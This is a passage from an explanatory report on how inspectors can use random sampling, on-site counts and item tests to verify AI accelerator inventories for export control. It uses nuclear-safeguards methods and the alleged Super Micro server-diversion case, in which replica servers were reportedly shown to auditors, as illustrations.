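Halving the success rate doubles the number of visits for small groups and more than quadruples it for large ones. A run needs few large groups, so inspectors who overlook one have little chance of finding another and have to return to places they have already visited.

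"Half the time" can also mean two things. If an inspector is tired or hurried and overlooks half the fakes at random, more checks will help. But all the fakes at a site may come from the same workshop, in which case the test may work on all of them or on none. If there is an even chance that it works on that kind of fake, no number of checks can raise the overall chance of detection above 50 percent. The IAEA similarly notes that repeating a measurement with an instrument reduces random errors but not systematic ones. In the worst case, the inspector reads only labels and every fake has a convincing one, so checking all 10,000 chips would find no fakes.

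Nuclear inspectors deal with imperfect tests by using a crude one on many items and a precise one on a few. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann set out the mathematics for a series of increasingly sensitive measurements on smaller and smaller samples in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. In the IAEA's uranium plant example, the crude instrument detects a loss of more than a fifth of a container's uranium. To stay below that limit, a thief has to take material from at least 375 containers instead of 75, so 96 precise measurements are enough.

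That saving also applies to servers with one or two chips removed, because a thief who takes fewer chips from each server has to open more servers. It does not apply to fake chips, because an operator does not need more of them when they are harder to recognize. An inspector who suspects good fakes therefore has to use the precise test on the full sample or accept a lower chance of finding them.

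### What a clean result rules out

Finding every chip in a sample does not prove that none are missing. NAPPO tells plant inspectors that sampling can never prove a pest absent, only show, at a chosen confidence level, that it is rarer than some limit. If n randomly chosen chips are all present and genuine, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the share missing is below about 3.0/n. With one unexplained failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

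The 3.0 comes from finding the largest missing share that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean sample. If a share p of the chips is missing, the chance that n checks all come back clean is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is 3.0. If one check fails, the inspector instead uses the chance of finding at most one failure, which falls to 5 percent when np is about 4.7.

After 294 clean checks, the limit for the example site is about 1 percent, or 100 chips. After 293 successes and one unexplained failure, it is about 1.6 percent, or 160 chips. The most likely number in the second case is about 34, but the inspector cannot rule out 160 at this level of confidence. If the inspector read all eight chips in each of 37 servers and whole servers may be missing, n is 37, not 296. Even with a clean result, the inspector then cannot rule out a shortfall of about 8 percent.

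"95 percent confident" means that a site with a shortfall at the limit would pass only one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the operator is honest. That chance also depends on the operator's history, so the inspector should have more doubt about a clean result from a company with a smuggling record than about one from a company with none.

The plans in the 1982 IAEA manual treat a single defect as a detection. An inspector of chips may prefer to enlarge the sample after one failure, and the agency's glossary includes follow-up plans for this. Getting the limit back down to 1 percent takes about 180 more checks without another failure. But this gives a dishonest site a second chance, so a site with 100 chips missing would pass about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent under the original test. An inspector who keeps adding checks until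 the results look good will eventually pass almost any site, so the inspector should choose the rule before the visit.

### Random, risk-weighted and value-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every chip has the same chance of selection, so the inspector can apply the formulas without knowing where a problem is likely to be. A systematic sample, such as every fifth item on the list, is easier to draw but easier to predict. At a site with eight-chip servers, taking every eighth entry from a list in rack order would pick the same slot in every server.

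Risk-weighted sampling checks a larger share of the chips where the inspector expects problems, such as those in second-hand or recently moved servers. Suppose 2,000 chips at the example site look risky and the other 8,000 do not. The inspector checks 200 of the risky group and 94 of the rest. If 100 chips are missing, all from the risky group, the inspector is almost certain to detect the loss. If they are all from the other group, the chance falls to about 70 percent, compared with 95 percent for a simple random sample of the same size. Risk weighting works well if the inspector's suspicions are right, but an operator who can guess them can take chips from the group that is checked less.

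*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests checking high-risk buyers more often and trusted firms less. It also suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips as long as that part of the market stays small. This condition matters because inspectors can't find missing chips among purchases they never check. Checking a small random sample of these purchases would be safer than exempting them all.

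Value-weighted sampling makes sense when some chips matter much more than others. Suppose a site has 9,000 older chips and 1,000 newer ones, each worth four times as much as an older chip, and a lender wants to catch any loss worth at least 100 older chips, or 25 newer ones. Applying the safeguards formula to each group gives samples of 266 older chips and 113 newer ones. A simple random sample of the same total size, 379, would detect the loss of 25 newer chips only about 62 percent of the time. An export-control official could use the same method with computing power in place of price.

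An operator gains nothing by splitting the loss between the two groups. The 1982 IAEA manual shows this with three ways of spreading a 1,500-kilogram theft across a plant's seven groups of material. The thief's chance of escaping notice in any one group can be high, but the chance of escaping in all of them stays between 4.3 and 4.9 percent. The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the thief chooses what to take and the inspector chooses what to check. The inspector's best plan is almost the same, with the number of checks in each group roughly proportional to the total amount of material in it.

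### Who draws the sample, and when the operator sees it

None of these probabilities apply if the operator chooses which chips to check. An operator that has 9,900 of its 10,000 chips can easily produce 294 of them. The inspector has to draw the sample, preferably from the seller's list, and only after the operator has committed to its own list. Otherwise the operator could remove a missing chip's serial number and later claim that the chip had been sent for repair.

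The timing of the sample's announcement matters almost as much. At a site with 100 chips missing, a random sample of 294 will contain about three of them. If the inspector sends the serial numbers a week ahead, the operator has a week to cover up the absence of those three and can ignore the other 97. The inspector can prevent this by revealing the numbers on the data-center floor, a few at a time.

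*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how such inspections could work under a treaty. Inspectors would arrive at random times and at short notice, and ask the operator for access to chips with specific serial numbers. Inspectors at the exits would check what left each room, so that nobody could move chips during the visit. Baker also suggests that sites could be required to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, because otherwise an operator could always claim that a requested chip had been shipped out the day before.

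Late disclosure also makes it possible to check chips by mail. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is meant to give the owner enough time to ship a chip from within the same country, but not enough to bring it back from a forbidden one. Air freight is fast, so the deadline may not be enough by itself. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, and under the CNAS plan, officials would check the package receipts to see where the chip came from.

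### What researchers have proposed

The CNAS paper contains the most concrete plan for export controls. BIS would keep a register of exported chips and draw a random sample from it every two weeks. The paper estimated that 1 million controlled chips were abroad in 2023 and calculated how many BIS would have to check for a 90 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing. Its formula is ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − N/S), where p is the chance of detection, N is the number of smuggled chips and S is the total stock. The result is 229 checks. Getting the same chance in every six-month period takes about 460 checks a year, which the paper rounds to 500. For a stock of 10 million chips, the figure is about 5,000 a year, which ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* also uses.

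The arithmetic is right. The formula assumes the same chip could be picked twice, but ruling that out would save fewer than two checks in a stock of a million. Clustering does not affect the result either, because BIS would draw individual chips from the whole register. The paper also proposes inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year, but that ratio depends on the number of smuggled chips BIS is looking for.

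CNAS writes that the number of chips smuggled into China should ideally be in the tens or hundreds a year, far fewer than 10,000. If 1,000 chips out of a million were missing, 230 checks would have only about a 21 percent chance of finding at least one. If 100 were missing, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one would take about 22,800 checks every six months, or 45,500 a year, and the largest program in the paper can handle 30,000. The plan could reveal smuggling on the scale of a large AI cluster, but finding no missing chips would not show that BIS had met CNAS's goal.

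If CNAS's cost estimates are roughly right, BIS has little reason to stop at 500 inspections, because more would improve its odds of noticing missing chips at little extra cost. CNAS estimates that the program would cost about $10.9 million a year with 500 inspections and $11.8 million with 5,000, since most of the money goes to staff who are needed either way. With 5,000 inspections in a stock of a million chips, BIS would have about a 92 percent chance of noticing a loss of 1,000 chips within six months.

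Smuggling may already be large enough for the smaller program to detect. Grunewald cites a later CNAS estimate that more than 100,000 advanced AI chips were probably smuggled into China in 2024. Even in a stock of 10 million, that would be 1 percent, and about 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Interpreting the result would be harder. In 229 checks, a real 1 percent shortfall would produce about two failures, while a register that nobody had updated for a year would produce about one innocent failure at the yearly replacement rate of 0.45 percent discussed earlier.

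*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on international agreements, proposes a way to find chips that took part in a forbidden training run. Each chip would save occasional snapshots of the model it was training, and inspectors would look for those snapshots. Inspectors would make 771 checks a year on an owner of 100,000 chips, which would give them a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. A run of that size would keep 314 H100s busy for a year.

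The calculation is almost the same as for missing chips. The 314 chips are 0.314 percent of the owner's fleet, but each saves a snapshot only once every ten days on average, so about 5 percent of them would save none in a given month. The paper reduces the share accordingly, as an inspector would for a test that recognizes 95 percent of fakes, and the formula then gives 771 checks. The run needs the same number of chips whatever the size of the fleet, so an owner of 1,000 chips would need only 7 checks and an owner of 10 million would need about 77,200.

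For the whole world, the paper assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculates that about 232,000 checks a year would be needed. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. CNAS also assumes 1,000 checks a year for each one-person office. That pace seems plausible when owners mail in single chips, but it would be harder to keep up if inspectors had to travel to each site and wait for technicians to shut down servers.

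Baker tests whether sampling would still be practical with far more chips. If there were 2.5 billion chips in the world and a serious violation required 10,000 to 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. The standard formula gives the same range, and the smaller violation requires the larger sample. Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors already examine roughly 140,000 items a year in their inventories, so even the upper figure is only about four times as many. These figures assume one round of checks a year and a test that never misses a violating chip. A test that caught only half the violating chips it examined would raise the upper figure to more than a million.

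Grunewald gives a much more optimistic estimate than the others, that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided that auditors visited larger sites more often. If each of those 420 inspections covered a single chip, they would reach only 0.04 percent of the million, so an inspection here has to mean a visit to a whole site. Even then, the auditor would probably detect the diversion only by checking nearly every chip at the site or if many other chips were also missing. At the example site, a visit with 294 random checks would have about a 3 percent chance of detecting a single missing chip.

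The estimate is therefore more believable for a site that has lost most of its chips than for one that has lost a few servers. The budget also supports this conclusion. Grunewald expects the audits to cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 a visit. That might pay for an auditor to count the servers and open a handful, but probably not to open the 257 needed to detect 13 dummies among 1,250.

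## Counting at the site and resolving mismatches

Suppose an inspector is about to visit the example site with a random sample of 294 serial numbers from the list of 10,000. Avellar and Grunewald outline a visit in which the inspector reviews documents, checks the inventory, collects photographs and then writes a report. Their outline leaves open some decisions that could change the result, such as when the operator has to stop moving equipment and how many missing chips should lead to a full count.

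BIS offers little help with these decisions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which looked at checks related to Russia and Belarus, found that BIS had not developed end-to-end procedures for end-use checks and that staff worked from several manuals, emails and on-the-job training. An end-use check also has a different purpose from a count. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, describes it as an on-site verification of whether a party is a reliable recipient of US items. An officer might determine that without counting many chips.

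### Documents to request before the visit

Avellar and Grunewald would have the site's operator supply the documents. BIS staff instead ask the exporter for copies of its shipping papers, which would be harder for the operator to alter, although BIS does not require its staff to obtain any.

| Document | Avellar and Grunewald's proposal | What BIS staff try to get, according to the inspector general |
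|---|---|---|
| Export license | Yes | Yes, with all its conditions |
| Export filing | In a separate check of documents | Yes |
| Shipping papers | Shipping and receiving logs | Waybill or bill of lading, purchase order or invoice |
| End-use statement | Yes | Not among the examples |
| List of serial numbers | Yes | Not among the examples |
| Rack map | Yes | Not among the examples |
| Names of the people who will guide the inspectors | Yes | Not among the examples |
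| Product description or pictures | Not among the examples | Yes, if possible |

The inspector can catch some errors before traveling by checking that the rack map shows 1,250 servers, that no serial number appears twice, and that the receiving logs include every delivery on the seller's list.

### How much notice to give

Avellar and Grunewald would allow both scheduled and unannounced inspections, depending on the risk and the company's record. Unannounced inspections give a dishonest operator less time to prepare. Financial auditors use surprise for the same reason. *Fraud Risk Resources*, from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, describes a requirement to make some audit procedures unpredictable and gives unannounced work as an example.

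An inspector can't easily surprise a company after asking it for a rack map and a list of guides. Regular reporting would solve much of this problem. BIS already requires data centers with its special approval to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so an inspector could visit one of them unannounced, with a fairly recent inventory list. At other sites, the inspector can announce the visit but keep the sample secret.

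Export-control officials often cannot arrive unannounced in another country. BIS staff notify the foreign government, the company or both, and arrange the visit with the US embassy. A treaty could shorten the notice period. Baker reports that countries under the Additional Protocol, the stricter form of nuclear inspection, agree to give inspectors access within two hours, compared with 24 hours under the older rules. Even a day's notice may be enough time to replace a small number of missing chips before the count. Thirteen eight-chip servers weigh up to about 1.7 tonnes, so one truck could bring them from a nearby site.

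### Checking people and stopping movements

On arrival, the inspector should compare the representatives' credentials with the names the company sent in advance. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this after describing the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Because this comparison would miss an impostor whom the company itself had listed, the inspector should also call the law firm, using a number from an independent directory, and ask whom it sent.

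The inspector should then ask the operator to stop moving equipment until the count is over. Avellar and Grunewald do not mention this step, but it would complement the exit checks that Baker proposes. A short freeze should cause little trouble, because at the yearly replacement rate of 0.45 percent discussed earlier, the example site would replace one GPU about every eight days. If a repair is urgent, an inspector can go with the technician and record both serial numbers. New deliveries can wait in the loading area, on a separate list.

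### Finding and reading the sampled chips

The inspector first walks the aisles, counts the servers and compares the rack map with the room. If the map is wrong, a technician could lead the inspector to the wrong server by mistake or on purpose. The inspector then chooses the order in which to check the racks and reveals the serial numbers a few at a time. To save walking, the inspector can finish one row before starting another, as long as the operator doesn't know which row is next.

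There are three main ways to read the numbers:

| Method | What the inspector learns | Effect on running jobs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the server's outer label | The server's serial number | None | It does not show which chips are inside, or whether there are any |
| Read the chips by software | Each GPU's serial number and UUID | Usually little | The operator controls the software |
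| Open the server | The labels on the GPU modules | The server has to shut down | It is slow, and the labels may be false |

If a team needed half an hour to shut down, open and restart each server, it would take about 134 hours to get through the roughly 267 servers that contain the sampled chips. Five teams working in parallel would take about 27 hours.

Reading all 294 by software and opening only some of the servers takes less work. The inspector should stand at each server while a technician runs the command, and check that the output comes from that machine. If the inspector then opens 59 servers at random and every label matches the software reading, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the label and software reading differ in fewer than about 5 percent of servers. This does not prove that the chips are genuine. Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to look for tampered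 stickers and probe the equipment to confirm that it works, and they suggest attestation as a stronger but slower check.

The inspector should photograph each label with the rack number in view. Avellar and Grunewald ask for a time and location stamp on every photograph, along with screenshots of the matching inventory records. The inspector should bring the camera, because the operator could change the clock and location settings on a camera it supplied.

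### Liquid-cooled racks and sealed boxes

In a liquid-cooled server, a metal plate carrying coolant covers the chip. Removing it to read the markings underneath could cause a leak or damage the chip, so few operators would agree to it for hundreds of chips. The inspector can instead read the label on the tray, use software to read the chips' serial numbers, and check that the reported rack and slot match the tray's position. If doubts remain, the operator can remove the plates from a few trays of the inspector's choice during planned maintenance. Until then, an inspector should stay with those trays or seal them.

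Chips in a warehouse, by contrast, are easy to reach but not switched on. A label on a sealed box shows only what someone says is inside. The inspector should open a random sample of boxes, read the labels on the modules and, if possible, power up a few servers. Numbered seals on the boxes can save work on the next visit. Physical checks are especially important here because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, location verification over a network does not work until the chips are installed and connected.

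### Running jobs and customers' secrets

An operator may object that a shutdown would interrupt a customer's work. Baker's rough estimate of inspection costs assumes that examining one chip interrupts 100 chips. If each interruption lasted an hour, the example site would lose 29,400 chip-hours to 294 examinations, or about 0.4 percent of what it supplies in a month. For comparison, Baker assumes that a nuclear power facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, which would be 480,000 chip-hours at the example site.

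The site could lose much more computing time if one training job uses all its chips, because shutting down a single server may stop all 10,000. Opening 267 servers in a single 27-hour pause would then lose 270,000 chip-hours, which is a good reason to read most of the serial numbers by software. The operator can also wait until the job next saves its progress before shutting anything down. An inspector should stay at the rack until then.

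Customers may also worry about inspectors seeing their data or software. Reading a serial number doesn't require access to either, so the operator's technician can type the commands and the inspector can look only at the output. Staff can cover customers' names on the racks before the inspector takes photographs. Some customers may still object to an inspector standing near their machines. Baker notes that governments accepted this kind of risk in nuclear inspections.

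The inspector should not replace a sampled server with another one just because the operator says it is busy or confidential. That would let the operator choose which servers to leave out. If the operator closes 125 of its 1,250 servers to inspection, a clean sample from the rest provides no evidence about the 1,000 chips in the closed ones, so the report has to list those chips as unchecked.

### Sites that could lend each other chips

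An operator with two sites could use chips from one to fill gaps at the other. The IAEA lists a similar way to conceal a diversion of nuclear material, in which a country borrows material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. Serial numbers make this harder, because a borrowed chip should be on the other site's list. But borrowing could still work if the inspector only counts servers or if someone has changed the labels. It could also work if two lenders have lists with the same numbers and never compare them.

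Counting both sites at once prevents all of these, since a chip can't be in two buildings at the same time. An archived PCAOB auditing standard also suggests counting inventory at all locations on the same date when there is a risk of fraud. The same date may not be enough for data centers an hour's drive apart, so the teams should start at the same hour, and neither site should move equipment until both have finished. The count should also cover any warehouse or related company close enough to lend servers, although inspectors may not know about all of them.

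Inspectors should also pool the serial numbers they read. Suppose an operator claims 20,000 chips at two sites but shows the same 10,000 at both, on different days. Each chip has a 2.94 percent chance of being in the sample of 294 at one site, and about a 0.086 percent chance of being in both samples. With 10,000 chips, the inspectors should expect about nine duplicates. Pooling works less well if the sites share only some of their chips:

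| Chips shown at both sites | Expected duplicates | Chance of at least one duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 8% |

Counting both sites at the same time is much better at detecting small loans of chips between them. If one site is 100 chips short and cannot borrow any, a sample of 294 chips there has about a 95 percent chance of revealing the shortage. When simultaneous counts are impractical, the operator can use software to read every chip at both sites, and a computer can check the full results for duplicates. The inspectors should compare UUIDs as well as labels.

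### Four mismatches out of 294

At the example site, the inspector finds 290 of the 294 chips in the right places with the right numbers. The other four need an explanation:

| What the inspector finds | Explanation | Evidence | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slots contain chips with other serial numbers | The operator replaced two failed chips and did not update its register | The seller confirms that it shipped the new chips and received the old ones | Present, with an error in the register |
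| One slot is empty, and the chip is in the repair room | The chip failed and is waiting to go back | The chip's label and a repair ticket from before the visit | Present but not working |
| One slot is empty, and nobody can find the chip | None | None | Missing |

The inspector's list did not include the two replacements because the seller in this example keeps repairs in a separate system from sales. If the operator had recorded none of the year's 45 replacements, a sample of 294 would contain 1.3 of them on average, so finding two is not surprising. The operator should correct the whole register, not just the two entries the inspector sampled.

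The inspector should accept an explanation for a mismatch only if someone other than the operator can confirm it or the inspector can see the chip. A repair ticket written during the visit is poor evidence, because the operator may have written it to explain the mismatch.

To find the missing chip, the inspector can search nearby slots and the spare-parts store, and ask when the operator's monitoring software last received data from it. If the operator produces the chip two days later, that shows the operator still has it, but not that it was in the building during the count. If it came from somewhere else, other listed chips may be there too. The inspector should therefore still count the missing chip as a failure unless entry records or other evidence show that it was on site all along.

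One failure in 294 gives the limit calculated earlier, about 1.6 percent of the chips, or some 160. This limit depends heavily on how many explanations the inspector accepts:

| Unexplained mismatches | Upper limit on the share missing | Upper limit on missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 210 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 310 |

An inspector who believed every story would report a limit of 100 chips, and one who rejected them all would report 310.

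### When to count everything

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the inspector report discrepancies and recommend further review, but they set no threshold for a full count. A sensible threshold depends on how large a loss matters. A lender that can tolerate 200 missing chips could accept one unexplained mismatch but not two. After two, it could first pay for a larger sample under a rule chosen before the visit, then count every chip if the upper limit on missing chips was still above 200.

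The upper limit should not be the only trigger. An official looking for a loss of 760 H100s could find 14 unexplained gaps in a sample of 294 and still be 95 percent confident that the loss was below 760. But the most likely number of missing chips would be about 480, which the official should not ignore just because it is below 760.

A single sign of deliberate deception should trigger a full count, such as a fake chip, an altered label, the same chip at two sites, or a server moved during the freeze. A lost chip may result from poor bookkeeping, but a fake with a genuine chip's serial number is unlikely to be an accident. An operator that refuses access to sampled servers should have to accept either a full count or a report that the inspector could not verify its claim.

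At half an hour each, opening all 1,250 servers would take 625 hours of work. The inspector can start by using software to read every chip, then investigate any that do not respond or are not on the list. But if the concern is fake chips or altered software, the inspector has to test the hardware in every server.

### Chips that are not on the list

The 294 checks started from the list, so they could not reveal unlisted chips. Suppose the example site also contains 40 unlisted servers, making 1,290 in all. The count from the aisle should reveal the extra 40 if the inspector can enter every room. To identify unlisted servers, the inspector picks 100 servers at random from the floor and checks their serial numbers against the list. This has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40.

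Three of the 100 are unlisted, all in the same row. The operator says that a customer owns the servers in that row and rents only the space. The inspector should read the serial numbers of all 320 chips in the row, ask the customer for proof of ownership, and ask the seller who bought them. A lender may only need to exclude the chips from the collateral. An export-control official would also want to know whether the customer was allowed to have them, and a treaty inspector would want to know why nobody had declared them.

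The inspector should report missing and unlisted chips separately, with the serial numbers for each, and never subtract one count from the other. If the list has 10,000 chips and the inspector finds 9,840 of them plus 320 unlisted ones, the building contains 10,160 chips, but 160 listed chips are still missing.

Inspectors who pick chips at random from the server rooms will not find chips elsewhere in the building. Baker suggests that they compare the building with its declared layout and look in areas that supposedly contain no chips. If the operator keeps some rooms closed, the report should list them.

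### Signing the report and wording the result

Before the inspector leaves, the inspector and the operator's representative should sign a record of which serial numbers they looked for and what they found. The operator does not have to agree with the conclusion and can add its own explanation of any mismatch. The final report that Avellar and Grunewald propose would give the number of chips checked, their serial numbers, any discrepancies with explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations for further action.

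For the example site, the main result could read:

The inspectors chose 294 accelerators at random from a list of 10,000 and looked for them. They accounted for 293, including two confirmed replacements and one failed unit in the repair room, but could not find the other one. At 95 percent confidence, no more than about 160 of the 10,000 are missing. The inspectors also found a row of 320 accelerators that were not on the list. They did not check who uses the accelerators.

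The inspectors looked for only 294 of the 10,000 chips, so it would be wrong to write that they had "verified 10,000 chips". "99.7 percent present" would also mislead, because that is the share found in the sample, and the share for the whole site could be as low as 98.4 percent. The report should also explain how the inspectors tested whether the chips were genuine, because the limit of 160 includes fakes only if the test would have detected them.

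The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers exports to China and Hong Kong, describes the three ratings BIS uses. "Favorable" means full compliance, "unfavorable" means signs of a violation, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check. A check can be rated unverified because the officer cannot determine what happened to an item. The missing chip seems to fit that description, even though the inspectors accounted for the other 293.

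A favorable rating requires no further action, so nobody may look for the missing chip. With an unverified rating, staff should put the company on an internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of its future license applications. An unfavorable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation. None of the ratings includes a number, so one missing chip could receive the same rating as a building the officer could not enter. The supervisor who makes the final decision therefore needs the full count and the evidence behind it. In the Russia and Belarus audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that staff had left shipping records or other supporting evidence out of BIS's case system for 111 of 157 checks. For seven of those, they could not find any supporting documents, including the officer's report of the visit.

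## Testing that a labelled server is real: the Supermicro case

An inspector with an accurate list and a random sample can still report the wrong number if fakes in the sample pass as real. The item test is how the inspector decides whether a sampled unit is the genuine, working machine it is said to be. The Super Micro prosecution shows why this test matters, because replicas allegedly stood in for servers that had gone to China.

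### The charges and where they stand

On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged its link to the three, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

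The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the price used earlier, about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, $510 million would buy about 2,040 servers, though newer models cost more.

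New US export restrictions due to start on May 13, 2025, may explain the rush. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1 about speeding up orders before that date.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove the case against either of them, and *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's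 Office for the Southern District of New York, says to treat every fact in the indictment as an allegation.

The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, Gerut (2026) reported in August in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The date may have moved again, since *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, December 1, 2026) reports that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027, but does not specify whether that is for the trial.

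Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has called the company a victim. An investigation led by its independent directors ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company disciplined several employees and dismissed some, but it published few details of the findings. Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged nine people, including two Super Micro employees, in a separate case, according to SecurityWeek's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

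A board investigation in 2024 had also found no sign that anyone at the company knew of diversion. It reviewed 11 export transactions, and Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was already under way at the time. Such a review can easily miss diversion if the paperwork is false, and prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1 prepared false documents showing Company-1 as the servers' final user.

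### What the auditors and the Commerce Department checked

Super Micro received $99.7 million of revenue from Company-1 in fiscal 2024, a small fraction of what Company-1 would buy across 2024 and 2025. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits. According to Nonpro Archive, the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds and weaken the audits.

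For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor employed by Super Micro. He also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. An auditor could have tested such a lease by calling the landlord and asking how much power the building had. At the 10.2 kilowatts per server given earlier, 2,000 servers would need more than 20 megawatts.

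Super Micro's team planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with non-working physical replicas in Super Micro boxes. Gerut reports hundreds of replicas, while the Department of Justice reports thousands. The larger figure fits better with a text message in which Sun allegedly told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. That many real servers, with eight chips each, would have held nearly 17,000 chips, more than the example site.

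At least one auditor allegedly did not see the units in person. According to the California news station KION, the indictment alleges that Sun brought photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Photographs taken by the company under audit can show little more than that some boxes had the right labels, and the photographer chooses which boxes to show. Liaw allegedly placed more orders within days.

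In December 2025, a BIS officer visited to carry out a post-shipment verification, a check on goods that have already reached the buyer. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun also allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the visit. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, but its announcement does not describe the officer's tests or BIS's rating of the visit.

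| Check | What the inspectors allegedly had in front of them | What would probably have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro audit, late 2024 | Access managed by Chang and Company-1, with a "friendly" auditor | An auditor chosen by someone outside the sales team |
| Super Micro audit, August 2025 | Replicas in Super Micro boxes, with photos and videos for an absent auditor | An auditor at the warehouse switching on a few randomly chosen servers |
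| BIS visit, December 2025 | Replicas with transferred labels and stickers | Comparing each label with the number that the running hardware reports |

The boxes themselves were a reason for suspicion. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI servers normally wants to run them, since they bring in no revenue in a warehouse and lose value as newer chips appear. Some delay is normal while a data center is being built, but the buyer should then be able to show the site and a date for its power connection.

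### Why counting more boxes would not have helped

If every replica had a convincing label, an auditor would not have found any fakes even by reading the labels on all 2,107 units.

With a test that reliably recognizes replicas, the auditor would have needed very few checks. If all 2,107 units were replicas, testing any one of them would have been enough. The auditor would need a larger sample only if most of the units were real:

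| Share of the 2,107 units that are replicas | Random units to test for at least a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 280 |

The auditor has to choose which units to test, because a dishonest buyer could keep a few real servers to show visitors. Suppose 100 of the 2,107 units were real. Company-1 could choose three real ones every time, but a unit picked at random would be real about 4.7 percent of the time, and three random picks would all be real only about once in 10,000 tries.

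Testing a few servers would also have cost less than the staging. According to Gerut, Sun allegedly said the August staging would need about 100 people, along with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. An auditor with a technician and a suitable power supply could have tested five servers in a day or two.

### From reading a label to testing the chip

Inspectors can choose from at least six item tests. The times below are rough estimates for one air-cooled, eight-chip server that is already in a rack:

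| Item test | Time and cost | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the outer label | Under a minute, no equipment | The case has the expected number on it | What is inside |
| Open the chassis | About half an hour, with a shutdown | Parts that look like the right modules are in the slots | Whether they work |
| Weigh the server and examine its parts | Minutes for a weight, an hour or more for an expert's examination | The hardware matches the maker's description | Whether it works, and whether it is the listed unit |
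| Switch it on and read the serial numbers by software | 10 to 20 minutes | The machine starts and reports the expected numbers | Whether the software is honest |
| Run a short computing task | Another 5 to 10 minutes | The hardware has the speed and memory of the claimed model | Which chips did the work |
| Ask each chip for attestation | A few minutes if the server is set up for it, longer if not | Chips with keys certified by the maker answered | Who owns them and, without further precautions, where they are |

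A label is still useful for finding a server and catching honest mistakes. Opening the chassis would reveal an empty case, but a careful replica might pass. The Department of Justice describes the units in the Super Micro case as nonworking physical replicas but does not say how complete they were inside.

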